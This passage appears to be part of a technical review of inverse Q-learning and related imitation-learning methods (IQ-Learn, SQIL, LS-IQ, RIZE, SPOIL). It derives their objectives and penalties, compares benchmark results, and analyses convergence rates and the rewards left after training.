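The softmax policy therefore gives the highest soft value in every state at once. If φ never decreases, a higher soft value lowers both terms of J, so the softmax is also the policy that minimizes J. No inner loop of reinforcement learning is necessary, and the learner can simply maximize

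J*(Q) = Σ ρ_E φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

This function is concave in Q. The log-sum-exp is convex, so Q − γE[V(s′)] is concave, and a concave, non-decreasing function of a concave function is concave. Garg and colleagues prove that the maximum corresponds to the saddle point of the original problem in r and π, so the change of variable doesn't affect the solution.

Entropy determines the formula that replaces the minimization over policies. Another strictly convex penalty Ω would also work in principle, with its conjugate Ω*(Q(s,·)) replacing the log-sum-exp and the gradient of Ω* replacing the softmax. Without a policy regularizer, V(s) would be the maximum of the Q-values, which is not differentiable where two actions tie for the maximum.

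Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) argue in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* that this is why IQ-Learn depends so heavily on its penalties. Removing both leaves the expert's average Q(s,a) minus the learner's average Q in the same states, and the minimum of this difference over policies can be a highly nonsmooth function of Q. Their algorithm, SPOIL, improves the policy in small steps, each against the Q-function that makes the policy look worst. This lets them bound the gap between the learner's return and the expert's, which they see no clear way to do for IQ-Learn's objective. In their experiments on three small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander), SPOIL and IQ-Learn performed about equally well.

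### The chi-squared penalty

Garg and colleagues mostly use the penalty

ψ(r) = (1/4α) Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a)²,

which corresponds to φ(r) = r − r²/(4α). To find its conjugate, maximize (ρ_E − ρ)r − ρ_E r²/(4α) on each state-action pair. The derivative is zero at

r = 2α (1 − ρ/ρ_E),

and substituting this gives α(ρ_E − ρ)²/ρ_E. The sum over pairs is α times the chi-squared divergence. A summary table in the same paper uses the inverse parametrization, in which a penalty of αr² gives the divergence divided by 4α. Replacing α with 1/(4α) converts one into the other.

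This φ decreases once r exceeds 2α, which breaks the assumption that it never does. Garg and colleagues repair the argument by pointing out that the optimal reward, 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), never exceeds 2α. A unique saddle point still exists, but J* need not be concave at Q-functions that imply rewards above 2α, and training can pass through such functions. A policy update that follows the gradient of J can move away from the softmax of Q at these Q-functions. IQ-Learn avoids this by always moving the policy towards the softmax.

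The complete problem is to minimize α times the chi-squared divergence, minus the entropy. No policy optimizes both terms unless the expert acts uniformly at random. For the bandit expert that picks four arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the learner's probabilities at α = 1 are about 0.14, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.35. The corresponding rewards are −0.71, −0.22, 0.06 and 0.24, and their softmax is exactly the learner's policy. Reducing the weight on entropy to 0.01, a value Garg and colleagues often used, brings every probability to within 0.001 of the expert's.

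An entropy weight of λ multiplies the logarithm in the soft value, as in the restatement of IQ-Learn in *RIZE* (2025). The softmax then uses Q/λ.

### The loss, online and offline

Written out for the chi-squared penalty, the learner maximizes

Σ ρ_E [Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]]
− (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]
− (1/4α) Σ ρ_E [Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]]².

The first line is the expert's return under the reward that Q implies. The second subtracts the best entropy-regularized return any policy could achieve under the same reward. The third keeps the rewards on the expert's pairs small.

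Estimating the second line from starting states alone caused overfitting, because training pushed down the value of those few states. Because terms cancel along trajectories, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) under any policy's occupancy measure equals (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], so the learner can instead estimate it from whatever transitions it has. The online variant draws half of these transitions from the learner's recorded experience and half from the expert's. The offline variant uses only the expert's, so it never interacts with the environment.

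In the offline variant, the first two lines combine into the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s). This difference equals log π_Q(a|s), so the average is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximizes. Kang derives the identity for the exact objective, so it holds even with unlimited data. The squared penalty is therefore the only part of the exact objective that involves the dynamics or varies among rewards in the same shaping class.

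Two small experiments by Garg and colleagues suggest that using the dynamics helps. In the first, on CartPole with one demonstration, they removed the next state from the loss by setting γ to zero, and the learner's score decayed during training instead of converging. The second used a three-state problem in which an action from the starting state leads half the time to a state that the single demonstration never visits. Cloning averaged 54 out of a possible 100 points, and online IQ-Learn averaged 100.

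The squared term is biased when the dynamics are random. The learner sees only one next state per recorded pair, so it squares before averaging, which adds γ² times the variance of V(s′). Suppose that Q(s,a) is 1, that V(s′) is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and that γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The implied reward is zero, but each sample contributes a squared reward of 1. Kang shows that the same bias affects squared Bellman errors in general and disappears only when the next state is certain.

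With discrete actions, the algorithm needs only one network, for Q, and the policy is the softmax of Q. Each step samples transitions and changes Q to increase the objective. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so the learner keeps a separate policy network. It alternates between improving Q for the current policy and moving the policy towards π_Q with the update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Garg and colleagues say that the change to existing code takes fewer than 15 lines. Their continuous-control version also penalizes rewards on the learner's own state-action pairs. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ* that with this penalty, the softmax is no longer the exact policy step.

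After training, a reward can be read off for any transition as

r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Averaging over next states gives r(s,a). The next states have to come from the environment or a model of it, so the trained network alone is not enough to compute r(s,a).

### Imitation results in 2021

The most striking results were on MuJoCo with one demonstration. The comparison included GAIL; DAC, a GAIL variant that reuses old experience; and ValueDICE, which also learns a Q-function but updates its policy adversarially.

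| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

"One demonstration" here means a complete episode. An episode of 1,000 steps has five times as many state-action pairs as the four thinned trajectories in Ho and Ermon's smallest datasets. The gap on Humanoid also partly reflects GAIL's unexpectedly low score. Even with ten complete demonstrations, GAIL scored only 372, compared with 2,057 for cloning and 5,288 for IQ-Learn. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had matched its expert on Humanoid with 80 thinned trajectories, which probably contained fewer pairs than ten complete ones, so the length of training or the settings seem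 more likely than a lack of data to have caused GAIL's failure. IQ-Learn's scores are still close to the expert's on all five tasks.

On Atari games, with screen images as input, IQ-Learn was given 20 demonstrations. It scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, 320 on Breakout against 376, and 807 on Space Invaders against 823. It fell further short of the expert on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295, and beat the expert on Qbert. IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million. Its scores, normalized between random and expert play, were three to seven times those of SQIL, which trains on a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's pairs and 0 for the learner's.

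The evidence for the offline variant is mixed. Garg and colleagues found that it clearly beat behavioral cloning on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, and that it reached expert performance on Acrobot from one trajectory. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) got different results on the same three tasks in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. With one trajectory on LunarLander, cloning reached 103% of the expert's score and IQ-Learn reached 84%. With seven trajectories, their scores were nearly equal. On CartPole, both methods had perfect scores at every number of trajectories tested. Garg and colleagues had kept only every fifth or twentieth step of their demonstrations, which may have hurt cloning more than IQ-Learn.

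A follow-up test traced KL's poor result on LunarLander to the formula used for it rather than to the divergence itself. Reverse KL can be written with either f(w) = w log w or f(w) = w log w − w + 1, because the extra terms sum to zero. The second version performed noticeably better. Its optimal reward is −log w instead of −1 − log w, so a learner that matches the expert receives 0 per step instead of −1. Garg and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance, which did well on small tasks but was harder to stabilize on complex ones, so their online results all use chi-squared.

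### What a correlation of 0.99 shows

Garg and colleagues present IQ-Learn as a method for IRL as well as imitation, and their main evidence is the correlation between recovered and true rewards. On Hopper with ten demonstrations, IQ-Learn's Pearson correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. Its correlation was 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong.

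A Pearson correlation measures how closely paired values follow a rising straight line. It does not depend on scale or any added constant, so a correlation of 0.99 does not mean that the rewards are nearly equal. Scale matters for entropy-regularized behaviour because doubling every reward makes the optimal policy less random.

The Hopper figure also compares totals over whole episodes. It shows that the recovered reward ranks good and bad episodes much as the true one does, which would be useful for choosing between finished attempts, but the figure is much weaker evidence about individual actions. If episodes differ in length, even a constant positive reward can have totals that correlate closely with the true ones. In CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step, so the totals of any positive constant would correlate perfectly with the true totals. GAIL's 0.90 on Hopper is another reason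 for caution, because GAIL's reward becomes constant when the learner matches the expert.

Potential shaping further complicates the comparison. When rewards are discounted and summed over an episode, the shaping terms cancel except at the first and last states, so totals can agree even when single-step rewards differ. Comparing single-step rewards, however, can make equivalent rewards look different. In the two-room building, the true reward of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the shaped reward of 1, 5, −5 and −10 have the same optimal policies, but their correlation across the four pairs is only 0.33.

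*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes EPIC, a measure that accounts for shaping. It converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions, then computes a distance from the Pearson correlation of the results. Rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor have an EPIC distance of zero, as *STARC* (2023) notes. The correlations for IQ-Learn omit the conversion to standard form.

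IQ-Learn recovered rewards much less accurately on a benchmark from economics. In the bus-engine problem, a manager decides each period whether to maintain an ageing engine, at a cost that rises with mileage, or replace it at a fixed cost of 5. Kang and colleagues simulated a manager with known costs and measured the average percentage error of the recovered rewards. IQ-Learn's error was 114% with 50 buses and 119% with 5,000, so more data did not help. Guessing zero for every reward would have given an error of 100%. Their own method, GLADIUS, had an error of 3.4% with 50 buses and 0.12% with 5,000.

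The comparison is not quite even, because GLADIUS relies on knowing the true reward of one action in each state. That knowledge rules out shaping, which the percentage error counts as a mistake. Kang and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's result to its failure to enforce the Bellman equation. Kang's later lecture note gives a more convincing explanation. A reward computed from Q satisfies the equation by construction, but the data don't identify the true reward within its shaping class. An economist needs the true reward to predict what a manager would do under different costs, but not to reproduce the manager's decisions.

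### Dependence on the dynamics and the state-only variant

Garg and colleagues say the main limitation is that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't be used directly in a different environment. Q(s,a) includes the value of what followed the action in the original environment. If someone locks the door in the example with γ = 0.5, the reward for trying to cross stays at −0.35 if the learner stored it as a function of state and action, but becomes 0 − 0.5 × log 4, or −0.69, if it is recomputed from the new transition. They suggest training a separate reward model from the learned Q-function, but leave this to future work.

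The IQ-Learn paper describes the method as robust to distribution shift, which is different from learning a reward that transfers to new dynamics. In one test, the lander in LunarLander started in the top-left corner instead of the middle. The offline variant failed, while the online variant learned to fly to the middle and then land as the expert did. In another, a simulated arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes. With 50 demonstrations, online IQ-Learn scored 926, compared with 440 for GAIL and about 990 for the expert. The dynamics stayed the same in both tests, and the learner trained with the demonstrations instead of relying on a previously learned reward.

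Earlier work on adversarial IRL had argued that rewards are more likely to transfer if they depend only on the state. IQ-Learn has a variant for this purpose, which replaces the expert's actions in the first term of the objective with the learner's own:

Σₛ ρ_E(s) Σₐ π(a|s) φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

Here π is the current softmax policy, held fixed while the learner computes the gradient. For a given policy, the best reward satisfies φ′(r(s,a)) = ρ(s)/ρ_E(s). The right-hand side depends only on the state, so the reward does too. With the chi-squared penalty, the reward is 2α(1 − ρ(s)/ρ_E(s)). In a simulated maze, the recovered reward was high on all sides of the goal, whichever way the agent was moving.

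Garg and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the algorithm that solves for Q completely before each policy update. They prove that the f-divergence between the learner's and the expert's state distributions, minus the learner's entropy, never increases from one round to the next. The proof requires φ to be non-decreasing, so it does not cover the chi-squared penalty.

Since the variant never uses the expert's actions, it can also learn from recordings that lack them, such as video, but it needs more demonstrations. On Hopper, it scored 2,507 with one demonstration and 3,465 with ten, while the standard version scored 3,546 with one. On LunarLander, the variant scored 20 with one demonstration and 220 with ten.

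## How cost penalties affect stability, bias and the data needed

A cost penalty can help even when the learned reward is discarded after training. It limits how large the reward becomes while the policy is still poor, and it can reduce the effect of noise in a small set of demonstrations. How much it helps depends on whether it applies to state-action pairs from the expert, the learner or both, and on how the method handles the end of an episode.

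### Penalizing rewards on the learner's data as well

Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what IQ-Learn's continuous-control version optimizes when it penalizes squared rewards on the learner's state-action pairs as well as the expert's. With equal weight on the two sources, the penalty is

ψ(r) = (c/2) Σ (ρ_E + ρ) r².

On each pair, the reward that maximizes (ρ_E − ρ)r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ)r² is

r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ),

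which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Substituting it gives 1/c times Σ (ρ_E − m)²/m, where m is the average of the two occupancy measures. This sum is the chi-squared divergence between the expert and the mixture. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the expert and the learner have no pairs in common. (Al-Hafez and colleagues give the maximum as 1/2 in their main text, but their proof implies 1.)

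The table compares the two penalties at c = 1/2. At this value, the mixture penalty is IQ-Learn's expert-only penalty with α = 1, plus the same penalty on the learner's pairs.

| Learner's visits divided by expert's | Reward, expert-only penalty | Reward, mixture penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 10 | −18 | −1.64 |
| 100 | −198 | −1.96 |
| Expert never visits | −∞ | −2 |

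A ratio of 100 is easy to reach early in training. If the learner spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair where the expert spends 0.1%, that pair alone adds 9.8 to the expert-only divergence but only 0.05 to the mixture version. The expert's share is estimated from a few recordings, so the extreme reward may reflect a gap in the data instead of a serious mistake by the learner. A Q-function also carries that reward back to every state that leads to the pair.

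The mixture penalty complicates the policy step because the penalty now depends on which state-action pairs the learner visits. For a fixed reward, the learner should maximize r + (c/2)r² instead of r. Al-Hafez and colleagues' least squares inverse Q-learning (LS-IQ) can train an extra network to account for the added term, but the network made little difference in their tests. One likely reason is that r + (c/2)r² rises with r from −1/c to 1/c, so it ranks state-action pairs in the same order as r does.

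### Two fixed rewards

Completing the square turns the terms with r into

−(c/2) Σ [ ρ_E (r − 1/c)² + ρ (r + 1/c)² ],

plus a constant. The learner therefore fits the implied reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], to a target of 1/c on the expert's data and −1/c on its own. This is a squared Bellman error, the usual loss in Q-learning, with two fixed rewards.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) had arrived at nearly the same algorithm in *SQIL* while looking for a way to avoid adversarial training. Their learner runs soft Q-learning on batches drawn half from the expert's transitions, which get a reward of 1, and half from its own, which get a reward of 0. The best fit to these labels is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), the output of GAIL's optimal classifier. On the expert's state-action pairs, this effective reward falls from 1 towards 1/2 as the learner improves. Reddy and colleagues found that the decay did no harm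 if they stopped training once the loss had converged.

SQIL is also related to behavioural cloning. Adding a term for the value of the starting state to SQIL's loss makes its gradient proportional to that of cloning with a squared penalty on the implied rewards. Cloning raises Q for the demonstrated actions, and the penalty ties Q in each state to the value of the next. High values therefore spread to states from which the learner can reach the demonstrations, which gives it an incentive to return after straying.

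SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 differ from LS-IQ's symmetric targets in a way that matters only when episodes can end. If episodes never end, subtracting 1/2 from every SQIL reward makes the rewards symmetric and lowers all Q-values equally, so the softmax policy stays the same.

### Reward bias at the end of an episode

An absorbing state is one the learner can't leave, such as the state after a simulated robot falls and the episode stops. IQ-Learn gives these states a value of zero, which can create reward bias. The learner gains by ending the episode early if the rewards it would otherwise have received are mostly negative. If they are always positive, as in GAIL, it gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the expert does.

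Suppose γ is 0.99 and a clumsy robot receives a reward of −1 per step while it stays upright. Staying upright forever gives a return of −100, whereas falling immediately gives −2 and nothing afterwards, so the robot should fall. LS-IQ instead treats an absorbing state as one that gives its target reward forever. With c = 1/2, the state is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 in the expert's data and −200 in the learner's. Falling is then worth −200, so the robot should stay upright.

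Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on Humanoid with several training runs per version. With the corrected values and Q-targets clipped to between −200 and 200, the learner mastered the task and learned a Q-value of about −200 for falling. With clipping alone, the Q-value for falling was between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In the failed runs, the average Q-value of actions that did not lead to a fall was close to or below that of actions that did, as expected from reward bias. With neither change, the algorithm is SQIL with symmetric rewards. Its Q-values exploded, and scores varied widely between runs.

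The same bias may explain why the IQ-Learn variant that estimates the learner's return directly from its transitions did badly on Walker, Hopper and a new simulated Atlas robot, all of which often fall.

In the main comparison, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five runs per setting, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, IQ-Learn and SQIL. It also did well without the expert's actions, which it inferred from consecutive states using a model trained on the learner's own data. But the main comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture penalty. Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned c and the entropy weight for each task, but ran the baselines with their published settings on the standard tasks. LS-IQ also replaces the Bellman target on expert data with the largest possible Q-value, which was 200 in the Humanoid test. This change improved results considerably, but its justification is only intuitive,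 and the resulting loss differs from the one they derived.

### Targets that move during training

Fixed targets treat every task alike. Karimi and Ebadzadeh, in *RIZE*, let them adapt. They keep the term (ρ_E − ρ)·r and use the penalty

c Σ [ ρ_E (r − λ_E)² + ρ (r − λ_L)² ].

The targets λ_E and λ_L start at 10 and 5, and each moves slowly towards the average implied reward on its own data.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh state that the rewards stay between the two targets, but their proof minimizes the penalty alone. With the other term included, the best reward is

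(ρ_E λ_E + ρ λ_L)/(ρ_E + ρ) + (1/2c) (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ).

At c = 0.1, which Karimi and Ebadzadeh use for most tasks, a pair that only the expert visits gets a reward of 15 when λ_E is 10. λ_E then moves up towards 15, which raises the reward again. If the learner visits many of the same pairs as the expert, the gap between the targets settles at a finite value, which is larger when their visits overlap less. Adaptive targets therefore lack LS-IQ's fixed bound and rely on slow updates to keep rewards moderate. This is consistent with their result on Ant, where raising the learning rate of λ_L destabilized training.

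On Humanoid, Karimi and Ebadzadeh's method was the only one to reach the expert's level, both with three demonstrations and with ten. IQ-Learn's failure there is surprising, because it had nearly matched the expert from one demonstration in Garg and colleagues' tests. Karimi and Ebadzadeh had adapted IQ-Learn's one-demonstration settings for the test with three, and one of their two main comparisons shows only the best quarter of episodes. Their method also learns a whole distribution of returns instead of an average, which may account for part of its lead. An ablation on Ant supports the penalty more directly. Moving targets on both sources worked better than on either one alone, and the versions with one moving target got worse over time. The published version of *RIZE* adds expert-level results on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand.

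### Limiting Q instead of penalizing the reward

Moulin and colleagues take a different approach to stability. They start from

L(π,Q) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ Q(s,a) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) Q(s,a′) ],

the expert's average Q minus the learner's in the same states. If Q is the learner's own Q-function under the true reward, L is exactly the gap in normalized return between expert and learner. The maximum of L over any class that contains this Q-function is therefore at least as large as the gap.

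Without its penalties, IQ-Learn would minimize L over policies and then maximize over Q, and the resulting Q can fail to identify the expert's policy. Suppose the expert makes a single decision and goes left with probability 0.7, and let Q be q for left and 0 for right. The minimum over policies is 0.7q − max(q, 0), which has a kink at its maximum, q = 0. The two actions tie there, so Q gives no information about the policy. A squared penalty on the reward doesn't help, because it is also smallest at q = 0. An entropy bonus replaces max(q, 0) with log(1 + e^q), which moves the maximum to q ≈ 0.85, where the softmax of Q goes left with probability 0.7, as the expert does.

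SPOIL, Moulin and colleagues' algorithm, reverses the order. If q must lie between −B and B and the learner goes left with probability p, the maximum over Q is B|0.7 − p|, which is smallest at p = 0.7 even without an entropy bonus. The limit on Q acts as a cost penalty. In each round, SPOIL finds the permitted Q with the largest L on the demonstrations, multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) for a small step size η, and normalizes. It then returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

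The main guarantee requires every policy's Q-function to be linear in d known features. Up to logarithmic factors, d/((1 − γ)²ε²) state-action pairs from the expert are then enough to bring the learner's expected return within 5ε of the expert's. The expert's policy can be arbitrarily complex, and the learner never interacts with the environment. For general classes of Q-functions, the number of pairs needed grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

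In a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features, SPOIL imitated both a simple softmax expert and a neural network expert well, while cloning did much worse on the neural network expert. This environment suits SPOIL, and Moulin and colleagues note that the opposite case, a complex environment with a simple policy, is not unusual. The theorem does not cover the control tasks where SPOIL roughly matched IQ-Learn, because there SPOIL replaced the exact maximization with a single gradient step and used soft Q-learning for the policy.

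### When error falls as 1/N

The average over N independent trajectories typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√N, and many guarantees for imitation have the same rate. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for adversarial imitation with rewards between 0 and 1 and no further reward penalty. For n states, k actions and episodes of H steps, the bound on the gap in return includes a term proportional to H√(nk/N), up to logarithms. Another term comes from the randomly initialized reward and shrinks only as training continues. Xu and colleagues use this second term to explain why starting from a cloned policy helps adversarial methods so little. They propose also initializing the reward, using the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities.

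A squared penalty can make a different measure of error shrink faster with more data. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a mixture penalty like LS-IQ's with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a known reference policy. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. After N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the method's error is of order 1/N + 1/K, up to logarithmic factors.

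A one-variable version of the argument shows the effect of curvature. Let e be the sampling error in the expert's average, and let x be the distance between a candidate reward and the best one. Without a penalty, the error can change the objective by ex, and x can be as large as the reward class allows. With a squared penalty of strength a, the net change is ex − ax²/2, which is at most e²/(2a). Since e is proportional to 1/√N for N samples, this bound is proportional to 1/N. If N = 100, e = 0.1 and a = 1, the bound is 0.005, compared with 0.1 for an unpenalized reward that can be off by 1.

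The mixture also matters here, because curvature on the expert's pairs offsets noise in the demonstrations, while curvature on the learner's pairs offsets noise in its practice episodes. Zhou and colleagues' bound becomes infinite as the weight on either set of pairs approaches zero, so it does not cover a penalty on the expert's data alone. The theorem also assumes episodes of fixed length, a convex class of bounded rewards, function classes of limited complexity, and a class of Q-functions rich enough to contain the result of every Bellman update. It allows the expert's policy to be stochastic.

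This theorem bounds the saddle-point gap of the objective with both penalties included, not the learner's ordinary return or the accuracy of its reward. Zhou and colleagues state that the 1/N rate does not carry over to ordinary return, and a rough calculation shows why. Because rewards are bounded, a penalty of strength α shifts the objective by an amount proportional to α, while the sampling error is proportional to 1/(αN). Their sum is smallest when α is proportional to 1/√N, which gives the usual 1/√N rate.

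Four months earlier, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a 1/N rate for entropy-regularized IRL without a squared penalty on rewards. The entropy bonus provides the curvature instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can find the optimal policy for any weights. They also assume that every change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour, which rules out ambiguity from shaping within this class of rewards. The expert need not fit the model exactly. If it doesn't, the bound on the policy is relative to the best policy the class can produce.

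| Result | What the bound concerns | Error with N demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Policy: gap in return | 1/√N |
| Moulin and colleagues, linear Q | Policy: gap in return | 1/√N (N counts state-action pairs) |
| Moulin and colleagues, general Q | Policy: gap in return | 1/N^(1/4) (N counts state-action pairs) |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Policy: KL divergence between trajectory distributions | 1/N |
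| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Reward: squared error in the weights | 1/N |
| Zhou and colleagues | Regularized objective: saddle-point gap | 1/N, plus 1/K for practice episodes |

The different rates can describe the same estimate. If the learner sees 100 decisions from the expert who goes left with probability 0.7, the recorded share of left turns will typically be off by about 0.046. The KL divergence from the expert is then about 0.005, and the inferred difference in reward between the two actions is off by about 0.22. With 400 decisions, the KL divergence falls to a quarter, but the errors in the action probability and the reward only halve. If the true reward is 1 for going left and 0 for going right, the gap in return equals the error in the probability, so it also halves.

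## What reward remains when training has converged

In an adversarial method, the reward during training depends on where the learner still differs from the expert. Those differences shrink as the learner improves, so the reward left at the end depends on the penalties in the objective. Two conditions that hold at the solution determine this final reward.

### Two conditions at the solution

The joint objective is

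maximize over r, minimize over ρ:  (ρ_E − ρ)·r + Ω̄(ρ) − ψ(r).

Suppose first that the solution is interior, meaning the learner visits every state-action pair. At a solution, changing r alone cannot raise the objective, and changing ρ alone cannot lower it.

For r, this means that the derivative is zero:

ρ_E − ρ = ∇ψ(r).

Where ψ has a kink, it has a range of slopes, called subgradients, and ρ_E − ρ must equal one of them. Garg and colleagues derive that the condition becomes φ′(r) = ρ/ρ_E for a penalty averaged over the expert's data.

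For ρ, the derivative is ∇Ω̄(ρ) − r. It doesn't have to be zero, because the learner can only move in directions that respect the flow constraints. It only has to be perpendicular to those directions, and the perpendicular vectors are the potential-shaping terms. Therefore

r = ∇Ω̄(ρ) + a shaping term.

For Shannon entropy, the gradient is log π(a|s). The first condition links the reward to the remaining mismatch with the expert, and the second links it to the learner's own policy.

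### Without a policy regularizer

If Ω̄ is absent, r can only be a shaping term, so the sum of r(ρ_E − ρ) over all state-action pairs is zero. For an f-divergence, r also equals −f′(ρ/ρ_E), which falls as the learner visits a pair more often. Both occupancy measures sum to one, so subtracting the constant −f′(1) from r leaves the sum at zero. After the subtraction, r is positive only where the learner visits a pair less often than the expert does, and negative only where it visits more often. No term in the sum is then negative, so every term must be zero. If f is strictly convex, the learner therefore visits every pair as often as the expert does.

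Once training has converged, the reward is −f′(1) everywhere. This constant is 0 for the chi-squared, Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon divergences, 1 for forward KL, and log 2 in GAIL's version of Jensen-Shannon. GAIL's discriminator outputs one half for every state-action pair, so the reward it implies is constant and every policy is optimal for it. In practice, the discriminator is rarely exactly constant, but any variation left comes from the learner's remaining mistakes and estimation error.

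Another way to get a reward is to fit a Q-function to the converged policy and compute the reward from it, but this requires the Bellman equation to hold at each state-action pair. Kang explains that matching occupancy measures does not ensure this, because it constrains only weighted averages of the errors in the equation, so positive errors on some pairs can cancel negative errors on others.

### Without a cost penalty

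If ψ is constant, the two conditions reduce to Ho and Ermon's exact matching problem. Its solutions are Jeon and colleagues' reward t and all other rewards that differ from t only by shaping.

The reward is now informative, but the objective does not favour any one reward in its class, so two runs that imitate the expert equally well can end with different rewards.

### Both penalties in a two-action problem

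An f-divergence penalty and an entropy bonus usually conflict when used together. If the learner matches the expert exactly, the reward from a smooth f-divergence is constant, and a constant reward with an entropy bonus leads to the uniform policy. The solution is therefore a compromise between matching the expert and acting uniformly at random.

Consider one state with two actions, and an expert who picks them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Let p be the learner's probability of picking the first action. With the entropy bonus, the gap between the two rewards must be log(p/(1 − p)). With the chi-squared penalty, each reward is 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E). For α = 1, the two conditions combine to give

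log(p/(1 − p)) = 10 − 12.5p,

and the solution is p ≈ 0.723. The table gives this solution and five others, all with an entropy weight of 1 where entropy is present.

| Penalties | Learner's policy | Reward, first action | Reward, second action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 0.800, 0.200 | −0.22 + constant | −1.61 + same constant | 1.39 |
| Entropy and chi-squared, α = 10 | 0.789, 0.211 | 0.26 | −1.06 | 1.32 |
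| Entropy and chi-squared, α = 1 | 0.723, 0.277 | 0.19 | −0.77 | 0.96 |
| Entropy and chi-squared, α = 0.1 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| Entropy and GAIL's penalty | 0.606, 0.394 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Chi-squared only | 0.800, 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the entropy model's reward gap for this expert, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4. Adding a chi-squared penalty narrows the gap, because the reward can then be nonzero only where the learner's probability differs from the expert's. In the rows with the penalty, the first action has a positive reward because the learner picks it too rarely. Training a new policy on the α = 1 reward with the same entropy bonus would again give that action a probability of 0.723, not the expert's 0.8. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the policy at the saddle point stays close to the expert's but may not equal it.

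A small entropy weight makes the imitation more accurate but also shrinks the reward. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.01, the policy chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.799 and 0.201, and their rewards differ by 0.014. Dividing this difference by the weight gives 1.38, so in exact arithmetic almost nothing is lost. But if a neural network represents the reward, an error of 0.01 would be nearly as large as the difference between the two actions.

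Some penalties, such as a hard limit that keeps each reward between −R and R, avoid the compromise. The gradient of this penalty is zero inside the limits, so the learner can match the expert exactly with an informative reward. The reward gap of 1.39 fits within the limits if R is at least 0.69. If R is 0.5, the rewards settle at the limits and the learner's probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269.

AIRL avoids the conflict because its discriminator includes the learner's policy. The discriminator's optimal r is log π + log(ρ_E/ρ), and the policy step requires r to be log π plus a shaping term. So log(ρ_E/ρ) must be a shaping term, and the argument used for f-divergences again forces an exact match. The discriminator then outputs one half, as in GAIL, but r equals log π_E and keeps the full gap of 1.39. Kang notes that this result requires the policy to match the expert's and the discriminator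 to be flexible enough. Even then, r contains only the expert's log action probabilities, which supervised learning could estimate directly.

### The limit of a weak cost penalty

As α grows, the penalty on the reward weakens and the chi-squared rows approach the entropy-only row. The entropy-only row has a free constant, and the limit of the chi-squared rows corresponds to one particular value of that constant.

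To see which, multiply ψ by a small number ε, and let G(r) be the rest of the objective after minimizing over ρ. The learner maximizes G(r) − εψ(r). Let r₀ be any reward that maximizes G alone, which means that it explains the expert exactly, and let r_ε be the learner's solution. Since r_ε is at least as good as r₀ for the full objective,

G(r_ε) − εψ(r_ε) ≥ G(r₀) − εψ(r₀).

For any reward r₀ that explains the expert exactly, G(r_ε) is at most G(r₀), so the learner's reward r_ε has a penalty ψ(r_ε) no larger than ψ(r₀). If the solutions r_ε converge as ε goes to zero, their limit is the reward with the smallest penalty among those that explain the expert exactly.

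In the two-action problem, this reward is 0.28 for the first action and −1.11 for the second. Of all rewards with a gap of 1.39 between the actions, it has the smallest average squared value over the expert's actions. With more states, the penalty also determines the potential Φ in each state.

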